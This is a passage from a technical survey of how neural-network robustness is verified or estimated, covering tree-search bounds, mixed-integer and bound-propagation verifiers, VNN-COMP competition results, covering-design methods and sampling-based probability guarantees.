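The number of visits to a node thus grows exponentially with the number of visits its child needs. Once c is large enough, each step back towards the start adds another exponential to the tower. This happens because the bonus formula assumes independent rewards from a fixed distribution, but the rewards below a node change as the search uses earlier results to choose moves.

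In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) correct an oversight in the original proof and extend the result to the selection rule in AlphaGo and its successors. They show that UCT needs at least e^(e^25) plays to find the best reward in a chain of 16 steps. A variant with a larger bonus needs at least 2^1024 plays at a depth of 25, while a breadth-first search of the complete tree takes about 2^25 steps, or 34 million. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) uses the same chain to compare another kind of tree search with these methods, but warns that such examples do not show which is better in general.

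These bounds do not transfer directly to the image game. Orseau and Munos point out that their bound fails for a program that never revisits a finished play in a game without chance, and the cooperative image game involves no chance. DeepGame also samples its moves, so it never ignores a branch completely. Neither result shows that trained classifiers contain such chains, though they could conceivably contain something similar. An obvious feature might lead quickly to a moderately distant adversarial example, while the nearest one depends on a combination of pixels that look harmless separately.

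The size of the game tree is still a problem with sampling. If all moves have similar scores, a play has about a one in 10^41 chance of changing a particular set of 20 pixels out of 1,000, in any order.

Coquelin and Munos also propose safer rules. One treats every complete sequence as a separate option, which prevents the tower of exponentials, but the bound on the reward it loses still grows with the number of sequences. Another assumes that sequences in the same branch have similar rewards, so that a few samples can rule out the whole branch. Like the use of a Lipschitz constant, this depends on how smooth the rewards are.

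### Sampling when the moves are random

When player II moves at random, a program can estimate the value of a move without considering every possible next image. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) shows how to do this for any MDP that a program can simulate. For each of k actions in the current state, the algorithm draws C random next states. It repeats this from each of those states until it reaches depth H, then works backwards, averaging over samples and taking the maximum over actions. The running time is proportional to (kC)^H and does not depend on the number of states.

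For the image game, k is the number of features player I can choose from. With 10 features, 50 samples per feature and 3 rounds, the last level of the tree has 500^3, or 125 million, images. Classifying them at ten thousand per second takes about three and a half hours, whether the images come from MNIST or ImageNet. With 20 rounds, the last level has about 10^54 images.

Guaranteeing a bound on the error requires many more samples. The theorem applies to discounted rewards, but Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) noted in an earlier manuscript that the results extend to undiscounted problems with a fixed number of moves. For 10 actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of at most 0.1, the theorem's formulas give a depth of 101 and about 9 × 10^12 samples per action, or roughly 10^1410 steps in total. Fewer samples may well be enough in a particular game, but Kearns and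 colleagues show that exponential growth with depth is unavoidable without further assumptions.

The method saves no work when both players choose their moves, because each move then leads to exactly one image. Sampling a move's result 50 times gives the same image every time, so the sparse tree is the same as the full one.

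## Verifying robustness without listing images

Linear programming cannot solve the image game, as Wicker and colleagues said, but many network verifiers depend on it because their programs have far fewer variables. A linear program for the game needs a variable for every state, and so at least one for every perturbed image. A network verifier's program has a variable for each input dimension, two for each neuron (its total and its output) and one for each class score. For an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, that makes 1,594 variables. The game's program would need at least 10^374 for the same classifier, even if each dimension could move by only one step up or down.

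In the neuron-level program, each setting of the variables describes one perturbed image and everything the network computes from it. If no setting gives another class a score at least as high as the original class's, the network is robust at the original image. This proof needs no grid, step size or Lipschitz constant. However, the program only determines whether an adversarial example exists. It does not compute the value of a game against an opponent or the average result of random moves.

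### One neuron in numbers

Most of a typical image classifier is linear. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that the linear parts include convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections that carry a value past several layers. The main obstacle to verification is the ReLUs, which are nonlinear.

Suppose a neuron has total x and output y = relu(x), and x lies between −1 and 2 for all images within the budget. This range includes both negative and positive values, so the neuron is unstable, or undecided, and the solver cannot use y = x or y = 0 alone, as it could for a stable neuron.

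The simplest linear description of an undecided neuron is a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). It has three sides:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ ⅔(x + 1)

When x is 0.5, the triangle allows any y from 0.5 to 1, although the neuron always outputs 0.5. The solver may therefore include combinations of values that no image produces. This can prevent it from proving that a robust network is robust, but it cannot lead to a false proof of robustness. Wider limits on x make the triangle looser. If the limits were −10 and 20, the triangle would allow y to be as high as 7 at the same point.

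Tjeng and colleagues remove the error by adding a variable, a, that must be either 0 or 1:

```
y ≥ 0        y ≥ x
y ≤ 2a       y ≤ x + (1 − a)
```

With a = 0, the constraints force y to be 0 and x to be at most 0. With a = 1, they force y to equal x and x to be at least 0. These are exactly the two halves of the ReLU. A linear program with some whole-number variables is called a mixed-integer program, and it is much harder to solve than an ordinary linear program. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle again.

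Many recent verifiers use bound propagation instead of a linear-programming solver. They replace each undecided ReLU with one straight line below it and one above. Working backwards from the scores, they substitute one layer at a time to get a lower limit on the margin that is linear in the input dimensions. Minimizing that limit over an L∞ budget takes one simple decision per dimension, and a graphics processor can do the whole calculation for many cases at once.

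The choice of line matters. Suppose that class A's score is 2y + 0.5 and class B's score is x, which a shortcut connection carries past the neuron. The margin of A over B is then 2y + 0.5 − x, and its true minimum is 0.5, at x = 0.

| Description of the neuron | Margin it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Separate ranges for x and y (interval arithmetic) | −1.5 |
| Lower line y ≥ 0 | −1.5 |
| Lower line y ≥ x | −0.5 |
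| Lower line y ≥ ½x | 0.5 |
| Triangle | 0.5 |

Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, but of the three slopes in the table only ½ proves that the network prefers class A throughout. The CROWN method sets the slopes by a simple rule. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts them by gradient ascent to maximize the guaranteed margin.

### Splitting the undecided neurons

For a single neuron, minimizing a linear function over the triangle gives the exact answer, because the function reaches its minimum at a corner and all three corners lie on the ReLU. With several neurons, the approximation errors can combine.

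Suppose one input, x, ranges from −1 to 1 and feeds two neurons, y₁ = relu(x) and y₂ = relu(x − 0.5). The margin is 0.6 − y₁ + 2y₂. Its true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0.5, so the network is robust. But at that point the triangle relaxation of the first neuron allows y₁ to be 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the guaranteed margin is −0.15.

A verifier can resolve this by splitting the first neuron into its two cases. If x is at most 0, both neurons output 0 and the margin is 0.6. If x is at least 0, y₁ equals x, and the guaranteed margin is 0.1 even with a triangle for the second neuron. Both cases are safe, which completes the proof.

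In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem. If the bound doesn't settle the question, it picks an undecided neuron, splits the problem in two and computes a bound for each half. It continues until every case is either proved or yields an adversarial example. With u undecided neurons there are at most 2^u final cases, and a linear program settles each one exactly. The example had two undecided neurons but needed two cases instead of the maximum of four. In a problem with 40 undecided neurons, proving a case after three splits avoids checking up to 2^37 final cases, about 137 billion.

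The number of cases can therefore grow exponentially with the number of undecided neurons, which in the worst case is no improvement over listing images. A CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows up to 10^3780 grid images, or about 2^12,557, so a network with more than 12,557 undecided neurons could have more cases than grid images. Since finding an adversarial example is NP-complete, nobody expects any method to avoid this growth for every network. Branch and bound succeeds in practice when few neurons are undecided or when most cases can be proved after a few splits.

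Tjeng and colleagues tested their solver on an MNIST network with about 4,800 ReLUs and an L∞ budget of 0.1. The network has up to 2^4800 patterns of active and inactive neurons, and the budget allows up to 10^1339 perturbed 8-bit versions of each image. The solver examined an average of 1.91 search-tree nodes per image, and none for at least half the images. It took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, nearly all of it spent computing bounds on the neurons' inputs.

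Those limits explain most of the result. The program first computes rough limits with interval arithmetic, and solves slower linear programs only for neurons that remain undecided. It also drops any class that can never have the highest score. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the limits for all possible images instead of those within the budget, the average rose to 650 nodes and 58 seconds, and the program ran out of time on 0.5% of the images. It also helped that the network had been trained to be robust using a linear-programming bound.

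ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, gives more direct evidence that undecided neurons cause the difficulty. It rewrites a network so that more neurons are undecided but the output for every image stays the same. The rewritten network is harder to verify, even though the perturbed images and the correct answer haven't changed.

### From 300 neurons to millions

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs solved all 186 of these problems with a limit of 116 seconds each.

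The mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the maximum safe radius, the problem the image game was meant to solve. It also handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier and perturbations of up to 0.1, the solver found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved the network robust for the rest.

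Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best programs were converging on bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. The 2026 results followed the same pattern. α,β-CROWN won in both years. A newcomer called Vibecheck came a close second in 2026. Its developers used an AI coding assistant to write most of it over two months.

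The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a way of using splits without calling a linear-programming solver. In the earlier one-neuron example, the margin is 0.5 + 2y − x. In the half where x is at least 0, y = x, so the margin is 0.5 + x. If the program still lets x range from −1 to 2, it can guarantee a margin of only −0.5. But it may subtract βx for any β of at least 0, because x is not negative in this half and so the subtraction cannot raise the margin. With β = 1, the result is 0.5 for every x, which proves this case. For a neuron deep in the network, whose total depends on thousands of input dimensions, subtracting such a term is much easier than working out which images belong to each half.

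Later versions add cutting planes, extra constraints that exclude impossible combinations. For example, if two neurons can never be active together, their variables must satisfy a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. This rules out setting both to 0.7, which might be allowed if each neuron had only its own triangle relaxation. In 2025 the developers added a step that removes any part of a case already known to be safe. They reported that it more than halved the running time on one group of control problems.

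Branching accounts for much of the programs' success. Ladner and colleagues' competition included a deliberately simple entrant, SuperSimple, which looks for adversarial examples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting any neurons. On the collision-avoidance networks, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, while the best branching programs, including α,β-CROWN, proved all of them.

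### Results on CIFAR-sized images

The competition sets a time limit for each problem and runs the programs on rented machines of equal cost. A problem counts as decided if the program proves the property or produces a valid counterexample.

The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN on images with 3,072 input dimensions. The last three rows come from tests that the designer of a new problem set ran on all 10,000 test images before choosing a few for the competition.

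| Problems | Networks | L∞ budget | Time limit | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 200 cases | Two residual networks with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters | Carried over from 2022 | 100 s | 80% (64.5% in 2025) |
| CIFAR-10, 200 cases | Two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters | 1/255 | 100 s | 61.5% (62.5% in 2025) |
| CIFAR-10, all test images | Convolutional network (CNN-7) | 2/255 | 1,000 s | 93.4% |
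| CIFAR-10, all test images | Wider version of CNN-7 | 2/255 | 1,000 s | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, all test images | Both versions, trained for this budget | 8/255 | 1,000 s | 98.7% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. The CIFAR-100 problems exclude every image for which plain CROWN already gives a proof, so 80% understates how often the program succeeds on those networks. The transformer problems exclude both easy proofs and images for which an attack found an adversarial example. The figures for all test images overstate the program's success because they include images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. If those images need no verification, about 17% of the rest remain undecided for the wider CNN-7 network at 2/255, and about 2% for the networks at 8/255. The rise from 64.5% to 80% on CIFAR-100 may be partly due to the choice of images, which can change from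 year to year.

For any one network, a larger budget makes verification harder, but here the larger budget was easier to verify because the networks were trained differently. A budget of 8/255 allows up to 10^3780 grid images and a budget of 2/255 only about 10^2147, yet the program ran out of time far less often on the networks trained for 8/255. That training also lowered their accuracy. They classify about 57% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 84 to 85% for the networks trained for 2/255.

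All six models in this set, including two for larger images, came from certified training, which optimizes a network to satisfy the kind of bounds a verifier computes. Ordinary networks with the same number of neurons can be much harder to verify, so the results do not show that α,β-CROWN can decide 90% of cases for a typical CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Results on larger images

TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, lies between the two sizes. The network used for it in the competition has 3.6 million parameters and 9,408 input dimensions. With a limit of 100 seconds, Vibecheck decided 89% of the 200 cases and α,β-CROWN 88.5%. On all 10,000 test images, with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and a limit of 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN decided 97.6% for a CNN-7 network and 96.0% for a wider one. These two networks classify only about 41 to 42% of unperturbed images correctly.

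The largest image classifier in the competition is VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters and takes full-sized ImageNet images with 150,528 input dimensions. The program α,β-CROWN decided all 18 VGG-16 cases in both 2025 and 2026, with an average limit of 20 minutes per case. Wicker and colleagues had attacked the VGG-16 architecture with their tree search.

However, the perturbations in these 18 cases range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. The single-pixel cases barely need a verifier, because one colour pixel has about 16.8 million possible 8-bit values, and a program that classified ten thousand images per second could try them all in half an hour. The overall score shows that verifiers can handle a network the size of VGG-16. It doesn't show how large a change to the whole image they can prove the network robust against, or whether they can do so for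 a budget such as 8/255.

One industrial problem set has even larger inputs, of 1.2 million dimensions. All six of its cases had counterexamples, so it shows only that programs can find errors at that size. In a set of traffic-sign classifiers with up to about 12,000 input dimensions, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases and proved none of the other nine. Those networks use neurons whose outputs jump between −1 and 1, which suit these methods less well than ReLUs do.

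Robustness verifiers can now handle some networks with more than a million neurons, but going beyond a few million remains difficult, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025).

### Wrong proofs

A verifier that is complete in theory can still have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one, but it can detect a false claim of robustness only if another program finds a counterexample. In 2025, the verifier NNV appeared to prove the property in 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 cases. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed a rounding error of one in a million in the counterexamples, 19 of those answers counted as wrong.

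In 2026, a program called ACT claimed to have proved robustness in all 200 vision transformer cases, while the next best program managed 123. This result should be treated with similar caution. The problem set leaves out images with known adversarial examples, so a program that always answered "robust" would also have scored 200. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems in the main part of the competition. This does not show that its 200 claims are false, but no other program has confirmed them all.

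Some tests have answers their designers know in advance. One set was made by converting random logical formulas with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks, much as the proof of NP-hardness does. Four programs solved all 100 of these, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers. Another set contains counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. In 2026, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer on this set, its only one in the main part of the competition.

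Rounding can also invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, which divides x by 1 + |x| and should never decrease as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a slightly larger input gives about 0.93749994. Such errors can add up over many layers.

Checking the actual code would avoid this problem, but the available tools are far weaker. Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the programs and wrong answers for 3%. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

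### Searching a small region completely

Listing possibilities can still work if the region is small enough. Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska and others did this in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), shortly before the first paper on the image game. Their method chooses a few dimensions of the image or of a hidden layer's values, varies each in fixed steps within a limited range, and tries every combination. If none changes the class, it moves on to a deeper layer, using a constraint solver to relate the changes in one layer to those in the next.

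The search time depends on the number of chosen dimensions, not the size of the image. Ten dimensions with five values each give about 9.8 million combinations, which take 16 minutes to check at ten thousand per second. With twenty dimensions, the search would take about 300 years at that rate.

Working in a hidden layer can make a small search more useful, because changing one hidden value may correspond to changing many pixels together. The guarantee covers only the chosen region and kinds of change. As in the image game, the steps must also be small enough that the search can't miss a change of class between two neighbouring points. Tjeng and colleagues class the method as incomplete because it doesn't determine robustness for every image within an ordinary L∞ bound.

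### Covering many sets of pixels with one check

A program can also prove robustness to few-pixel changes exhaustively, by listing the sets of pixels that could change and using bound propagation to cover their values. If an attacker may change any five pixels of an MNIST image to any values, there are 2.4 × 10^12 ways to choose the pixels. For each choice, a neuron-level verifier can cover all possible values in one check by letting those five pixels range from 0 to 1 and keeping the rest fixed. Even at a thousand checks per second, going through all the choices would take 77 years.

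A single check can cover many sets of five pixels, though. If the network is robust when 50 particular pixels may all change freely, it is also robust when only five of those 50 change, so one successful check settles 2,118,760 sets of five. The problem is then to find a covering design, which is a collection of larger sets such that every possible set of five pixels lies within at least one of them.

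With seven pixels, for example, there are 21 pairs, but the following seven sets contain them all:

```
{1,2,3}  {1,4,5}  {1,6,7}  {2,4,6}  {2,5,7}  {3,4,7}  {3,5,6}
```

Seven checks with three free pixels each therefore prove what would otherwise take 21 checks with two free pixels each. For five-pixel changes to an MNIST image, the possible saving is much greater:

| Free pixels in each check | Sets of five covered by each check | Smallest possible number of checks |
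|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.4 × 10^12 |
| 20 | 15,504 | 157 million |
| 50 | 2,118,760 | 1.15 million |
| 100 | 75,287,520 | 32,400 |

The last column assumes that no set of five appears twice. Real covering designs usually have some overlap and need more checks.

A larger set is more likely to fail its check, because changing more than five of its pixels may produce an adversarial example. Such a failure doesn't rule out robustness to five-pixel changes, so the verifier covers the failed set with smaller sets and checks those. In the seven-pixel example, if {1,2,3} fails, the verifier checks {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. If a set of the original size fails under a complete verifier, the network isn't robust. Larger sets also leave more neurons undecided, which makes each check slower. The best size balances the number of checks, the time each takes and how often they fail.

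Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen built this method into a verifier called Calzone in 2023. It tests random sets of different sizes to estimate how often they pass and how long they take, then chooses the sizes that should minimise the total time. For changes of up to five pixels, it typically finished within minutes, and within a few hours on the hardest cases. A mixed-integer program can also express the limit on changed pixels directly, but the one they tried for comparison already failed to scale at three pixels.

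Shapira, Drachsler-Cohen and others followed this with CoVerD in 2024. It can use coverings whose sets differ in size, which gives it more efficient designs to choose from. Deleting pixel 7 from the example above leaves three sets with only two pixels, {1,6}, {2,5} and {3,4}, but the collection still covers every pair of the remaining six pixels. CoVerD predicts the distribution of set sizes before it builds a covering, so it can compare many candidates without storing them. It was on average up to 5.1 times faster than Calzone and proved some networks robust to changes of six pixels.

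These results are for images the size of those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. An ImageNet image has 50,176 pixels and about 2.6 × 10^21 sets of five pixels. Even if every check covered 50 pixels and no set of five was checked twice, a proof would need more than 10^15 checks.

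## Estimating the probability of misclassification

Sampling can estimate how often random perturbations cause misclassification. A program draws perturbed images at random, runs the network on each and reports the fraction it misclassifies. Each run is like tossing a biased coin whose chance of landing heads is the probability of misclassification. The number of runs needed to estimate that probability depends on the desired accuracy, not on the number of possible perturbed images, so a large image needs no more samples than a small one. Value iteration, by contrast, has to update a value for every possible image.

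### How many samples are enough

Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, gives a sufficient number. Marzari and Marchesini use it for recurrent networks, and it works equally well for image classifiers. Suppose N independent results each lie between 0 and 1. The probability that their average differs from the true mean by ε or more is then at most

2·e^(−2Nε²).

To limit this probability to δ, set the expression equal to δ and solve for N:

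N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001, so N is 7.6/0.0002, or about 38,000. N does not depend on the number of input dimensions or the number of states. The table gives the number of samples for smaller errors at the same confidence, and the time they take at ten thousand images per second.

| Largest error | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|
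| 0.01 | 38,000 | 4 seconds |
| 0.001 | 3.8 million | 6 minutes |
| 0.0001 | 380 million | 11 hours |
| 0.000001 | 3.8 × 10^12 | 12 years |

Extra confidence costs much less than extra accuracy. Raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% at an error of 0.01 takes only 73,000 samples.

Drawing a sample also takes little computation, even as images grow. For an L∞ budget, the program picks a random value for each dimension within its allowed range. For L1 and L2, Huang and colleagues describe methods that sample directly from within the budget. The alternative, drawing from the surrounding cube and discarding images outside the budget, would rarely yield a usable image in high dimensions, since even in 20 dimensions an L2 ball fills only about one part in 40 million of the cube. For L2, the program draws n values from a normal distribution and rescales them to a suitable random length. For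 L1, it draws n numbers between 0 and d, sorts them, and uses the gaps between successive numbers, starting from 0, as the sizes of the changes. It then gives each change a random sign.

The same formula applies to the image game with random moves if player I follows a fixed strategy and the reward is 1 for reaching the target class and 0 otherwise. Each sample is then one complete play, and 38,000 plays are enough whether the tree has 10^60 or 10^470 nodes.

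Finding player I's best strategy is harder, because the estimates for all the candidates must be accurate at once. For K strategies, dividing δ by K ensures this with probability at least 1 − δ, and each strategy then needs ln(2K/δ)/(2ε²) plays. A million candidates need only 107,000 plays each. But if player I chooses among ten features in each of S states, there are 10^S memoryless strategies. Since ln(10^S) is about 2.3·S, the number of plays this formula requires per strategy again grows linearly with the number of states.

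### When no sample fails

If the true misclassification rate is p, the network classifies all N samples correctly with probability (1 − p)^N, which is about e^(−pN). When p is 3/N, this probability is about e^(−3), or 5%. If no sample is misclassified, the rate is therefore below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For 38,000 samples, this upper limit is about one in 12,700.

Even a very low misclassification rate can mean a huge number of adversarial examples. A CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows up to 10^3780 grid images, and at that size a rate of one in a billion means about 10^3771 adversarial examples. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion requires three billion samples, which take three and a half days at ten thousand per second.

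Sampling is a poor way to rule out adversarial examples, even when the perturbation budget allows few enough images to list them all. In the earlier example, with 10^12 perturbed images and one adversarial example, a 95% chance of finding it would require about 3 × 10^12 random draws. Running the network once on each image takes about a third as long and shows for certain whether an adversarial example exists.

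Random perturbations can miss misclassifications that an attacker would find. For example, suppose a single neuron adds up the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image with weights of 1 or −1, and the class changes if the total falls by 200d, where d is the L∞ budget. An attacker who moves every dimension in the harmful direction can lower the total by 3,072d, so 7% of the budget is enough to change the class. Independent random changes drawn uniformly between −d and d mostly cancel out. Their sum has a standard deviation of 32d, so a fall of 200d is more than six standard deviations from the average and occurs in about two of every ten billion samples.

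The confidence level also applies to one image at a time. If a tester checks 10,000 images and wants 95% confidence that every limit is correct, δ has to fall from 0.05 to 0.000005 per image. The limit for an image without failures then rises from 3/N to about 12/N.

### The choice of distribution

A sampling guarantee covers only the distribution the program samples from. Huang and colleagues mention a raindrop on the camera and changes in light as reasons to study random perturbations, but their test samples uniformly from the images within the budget. Stronger light would brighten all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image together. A uniform draw has about a one in 10^925 chance of doing the same.

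A result for a large budget doesn't apply to a smaller one either. Fewer than one in 10^848 of the grid images within 8/255 are also within 4/255, so a test at 8/255 would practically never sample one of these.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026) measured how much the sampling distribution can affect the estimate. They trained a recurrent network to steer an agent through a 4 × 4 grid, and asked what share of the network's possible memory states would make it collide with an obstacle. Sampling a million memory states uniformly gave an estimate of 23.87%. An exact calculation over only the states the network can reach gave 1.44%. At 99.9% confidence, the sampling error for a million draws is only 0.2 percentage points, so almost all of the difference came from sampling states that never occur. When they trained a second network to filter out unreachable states, the estimate fell to 1.42%.

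Their method ran in well under a second on networks with up to 32 memory values, while the exact calculation timed out after 45 minutes on a network with 12. However, the faster method's guarantee also depends on the training runs having covered the reachable states well.

### Testing against a tolerated failure rate

Sometimes a user only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit, ε. Huang and colleagues' test for ε-weakened robustness decides this by drawing up to a fixed number of images. It accepts if the share of correct answers exceeds 1 − ε by a safety margin, and it stops early if the remaining samples can't change the decision.

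The largest inputs in their experiments were 224 × 224 colour images. For a ResNet50 network, one test took 4.4 seconds with ε = 0.01 and 46 seconds with ε = 0.001.

They also compared random and worst-case robustness on a small CIFAR-10 network. At an L∞ radius of 18.49 brightness levels out of 255, 70% of the test images passed with ε = 0.001. The verifier ERAN could usually prove full robustness only for radii below 2. The two results measure different properties, and ERAN's radii are lower limits that may be far below the true ones. But attacks on popular CIFAR-10 networks succeed on almost every image at a radius of 8, so the verifier's weakness doesn't fully explain the gap.

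The test can also show that a misclassified image is an isolated error in a region where the network is usually right. For 4.18% of the images that the RegNetX network misclassified, it correctly classified more than 99% of the perturbed versions within a radius of 52.86 levels.

Huang and colleagues state the wrong error rates. They set the chance of passing a network that should fail at 0.1%, but their formula uses p(1 − p) as the standard deviation of a single result. The correct value is √(p(1 − p)), which is about ten times larger when p is 0.99. With ε = 0.01, their formula gives 891 samples and allows up to seven misclassifications. A network that misclassifies exactly 1% of the images should fail, but it would pass about a third of the time.

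With the correct standard deviation, the same test needs about 11,000 samples, which ResNet50 would process in roughly a minute. The published radii are probably not far off, because a network with twice the tolerated failure rate would pass the original test only about 0.3% of the time.

The result for DenseNet121 also looks suspect, because the average radius falls from 64.31 to 61.75 levels when ε rises from 0.15 to 0.20. A more tolerant test can't have a smaller true radius. The error may come from the search for the radius, which assumes that the share of adversarial examples always grows with the radius. Huang and colleagues acknowledge they haven't proved this.

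### Sampling only where failures are possible

When failures are rare, plain sampling spends nearly all its effort on images that the network classifies correctly. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose finding the regions where failures could occur and sampling only there. Their property concerns pairs of nearby inputs drawn from a realistic distribution. The distance between the network's two outputs should be at most k times the distance between the inputs, except with a small probability ε. The algorithm has four steps:

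1. Combine two copies of the network into one that takes a pair of inputs.
2. Work backwards from the outputs that violate the property, using abstract interpretation, which replaces complicated sets with simpler ones that contain them. The result is a collection of flat-sided regions, or polyhedra, that together contain every violating pair.
3. Draw pairs inside each polyhedron, discard those that are too far apart, and check the rest.
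4. Weight the share of violations by the probability of the polyhedron, add up the results and compare the total with ε.

Importance sampling draws samples from a region of interest and then corrects for the region's probability. Suppose the polyhedra have a total probability of 10^−4 and 1% of the pairs inside them violate the property, so the overall violation rate is 10^−6. By Hoeffding's formula, 3.8 million samples are enough to estimate the 1% share to within 0.001, and therefore the overall rate to within 10^−7. Plain sampling would need 3.8 × 10^14 samples for the same error.

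Mangal and colleagues were still implementing the algorithm and reported no experiments, so they give no maximum input size to compare. The algorithm would probably be difficult to use on images, because the number of polyhedra can grow exponentially with the number of undecided neurons, and finding the probability of even one polyhedron is hard in thousands of dimensions. The algorithm also has no rule for choosing the number of samples, so its answer has no stated confidence.

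### Counting adversarial examples approximately

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the absolute error, which is of little use when the true rate is tiny. An estimate of zero with an error of 0.01 is consistent with a rate of 10^−5 or 10^−30. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, instead estimate the number of adversarial examples to within a chosen factor.

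The program NPAQ works on binarised networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1 and whose neurons output one of two values. It translates the network and the perturbation budget into a logical formula that is true exactly for the adversarial examples. A random hash function then divides the solutions into buckets of roughly equal size, and a logic solver lists the solutions in one bucket. If there are 16,384 buckets and the chosen one contains 61 solutions, the estimated number of adversarial examples is 61 × 16,384, or about a million.

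By default, NPAQ's estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% confidence. If the true count is 1,000, the estimate should fall between 556 and 1,800. Cutting the permitted error from 80% to 10% made three test problems take 11 to 26 times as long but changed the counts by less than 10%.

A method with this kind of guarantee has to distinguish zero adversarial examples from one, however many images there are. Baluta and colleagues point out that no fast sampling method can provide the guarantee in general unless NP equals RP, the class of problems that a fast randomised program can solve with errors in only one direction. NPAQ avoids this limit by calling a logic solver, which may take exponential time.

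Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on MNIST digits shrunk to 10 × 10 black-or-white pixels, using networks with up to 51,410 parameters. For robustness, they considered flipping up to five pixels, which gives at most about 75 million images. At ten thousand images per second, a program could run the network on all of them in about two hours. NPAQ had 24 hours per problem, and on the largest network it still ran out of time on 17 of the 30 problems with five flipped pixels.

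Plain sampling would also have been enough for these robustness problems. The average share of misclassified images with five flipped pixels ranged from 22% to 39% across the four network designs, and 38,000 samples would give any one image's share to within one percentage point. NPAQ is more useful when the set of inputs is too large to list and the solutions may be too rare to find by sampling. In another experiment, it took the 2^96 images containing a hidden trigger pattern and counted how many a network would assign to an attacker's chosen class.

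### Bounds that hold with certainty

Branch and bound can compute bounds on a probability without sampling error. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) present PV, a program that divides the possible inputs into boxes and uses bound propagation to check whether the inputs in each box violate the property. If all of them do, PV adds the box's probability to the lower bound on the probability of a violation. If none do, it subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound. If bound propagation can't establish either, PV splits the box.

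Suppose a network has one input, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and fails whenever the input exceeds 0.3. The true failure rate is 0.7.

| Boxes decided so far | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 fails | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.25 is safe | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 fails | 0.625 | 0.75 |

With one input, only one unclear box remains at each stage, but with n inputs the boundary between safe and failing inputs is a surface that can pass through a huge number of boxes. Halving every side of a box produces 2^n smaller ones, so the method suits networks with few inputs. Verifiers for worst-case robustness avoid this growth by splitting neurons instead, but Boetius and colleagues note that this creates regions whose probabilities take a lot of computation to find.

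For three of the collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, PV bounded the failure rate within a range of less than 0.7 percentage points in an hour or less. For one network, the range was 1.12% to 1.75%. A program that computes the exact rate took 8 hours and 46 minutes to find 1.43%. Sampling could match the width of PV's range with about 383,000 runs of the network, but only with 99.9% confidence.

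Boetius and colleagues built MiniACSIncome, a benchmark based on US census data, to find the limits of their method. Each problem is to determine whether a network that predicts high incomes satisfies a fairness condition on how often it does so for men and women. The problems range from one input variable with two possible inputs to eight variables with 2.4 billion. PV was faster than listing every input only with four or more variables. It solved the seven-variable problem in under 30 minutes but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. The eight-variable problem has about half as many inputs as there are two-pixel changes to an ImageNet image when each pixel can take only its two extreme values.

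The number of neurons mattered much less. With four input variables, PV's running time barely changed as networks grew to 10,000 neurons, though Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks may not have learned more complicated boundaries.

| Method | Largest input handled | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' test | 224 × 224 colour image | Small chance of a wrong decision, once the formula is corrected |
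| Mangal and colleagues' algorithm | No experiments | Estimate without a stated confidence |
| NPAQ | 100 black-or-white pixels | Count within a chosen factor, with a chosen confidence |
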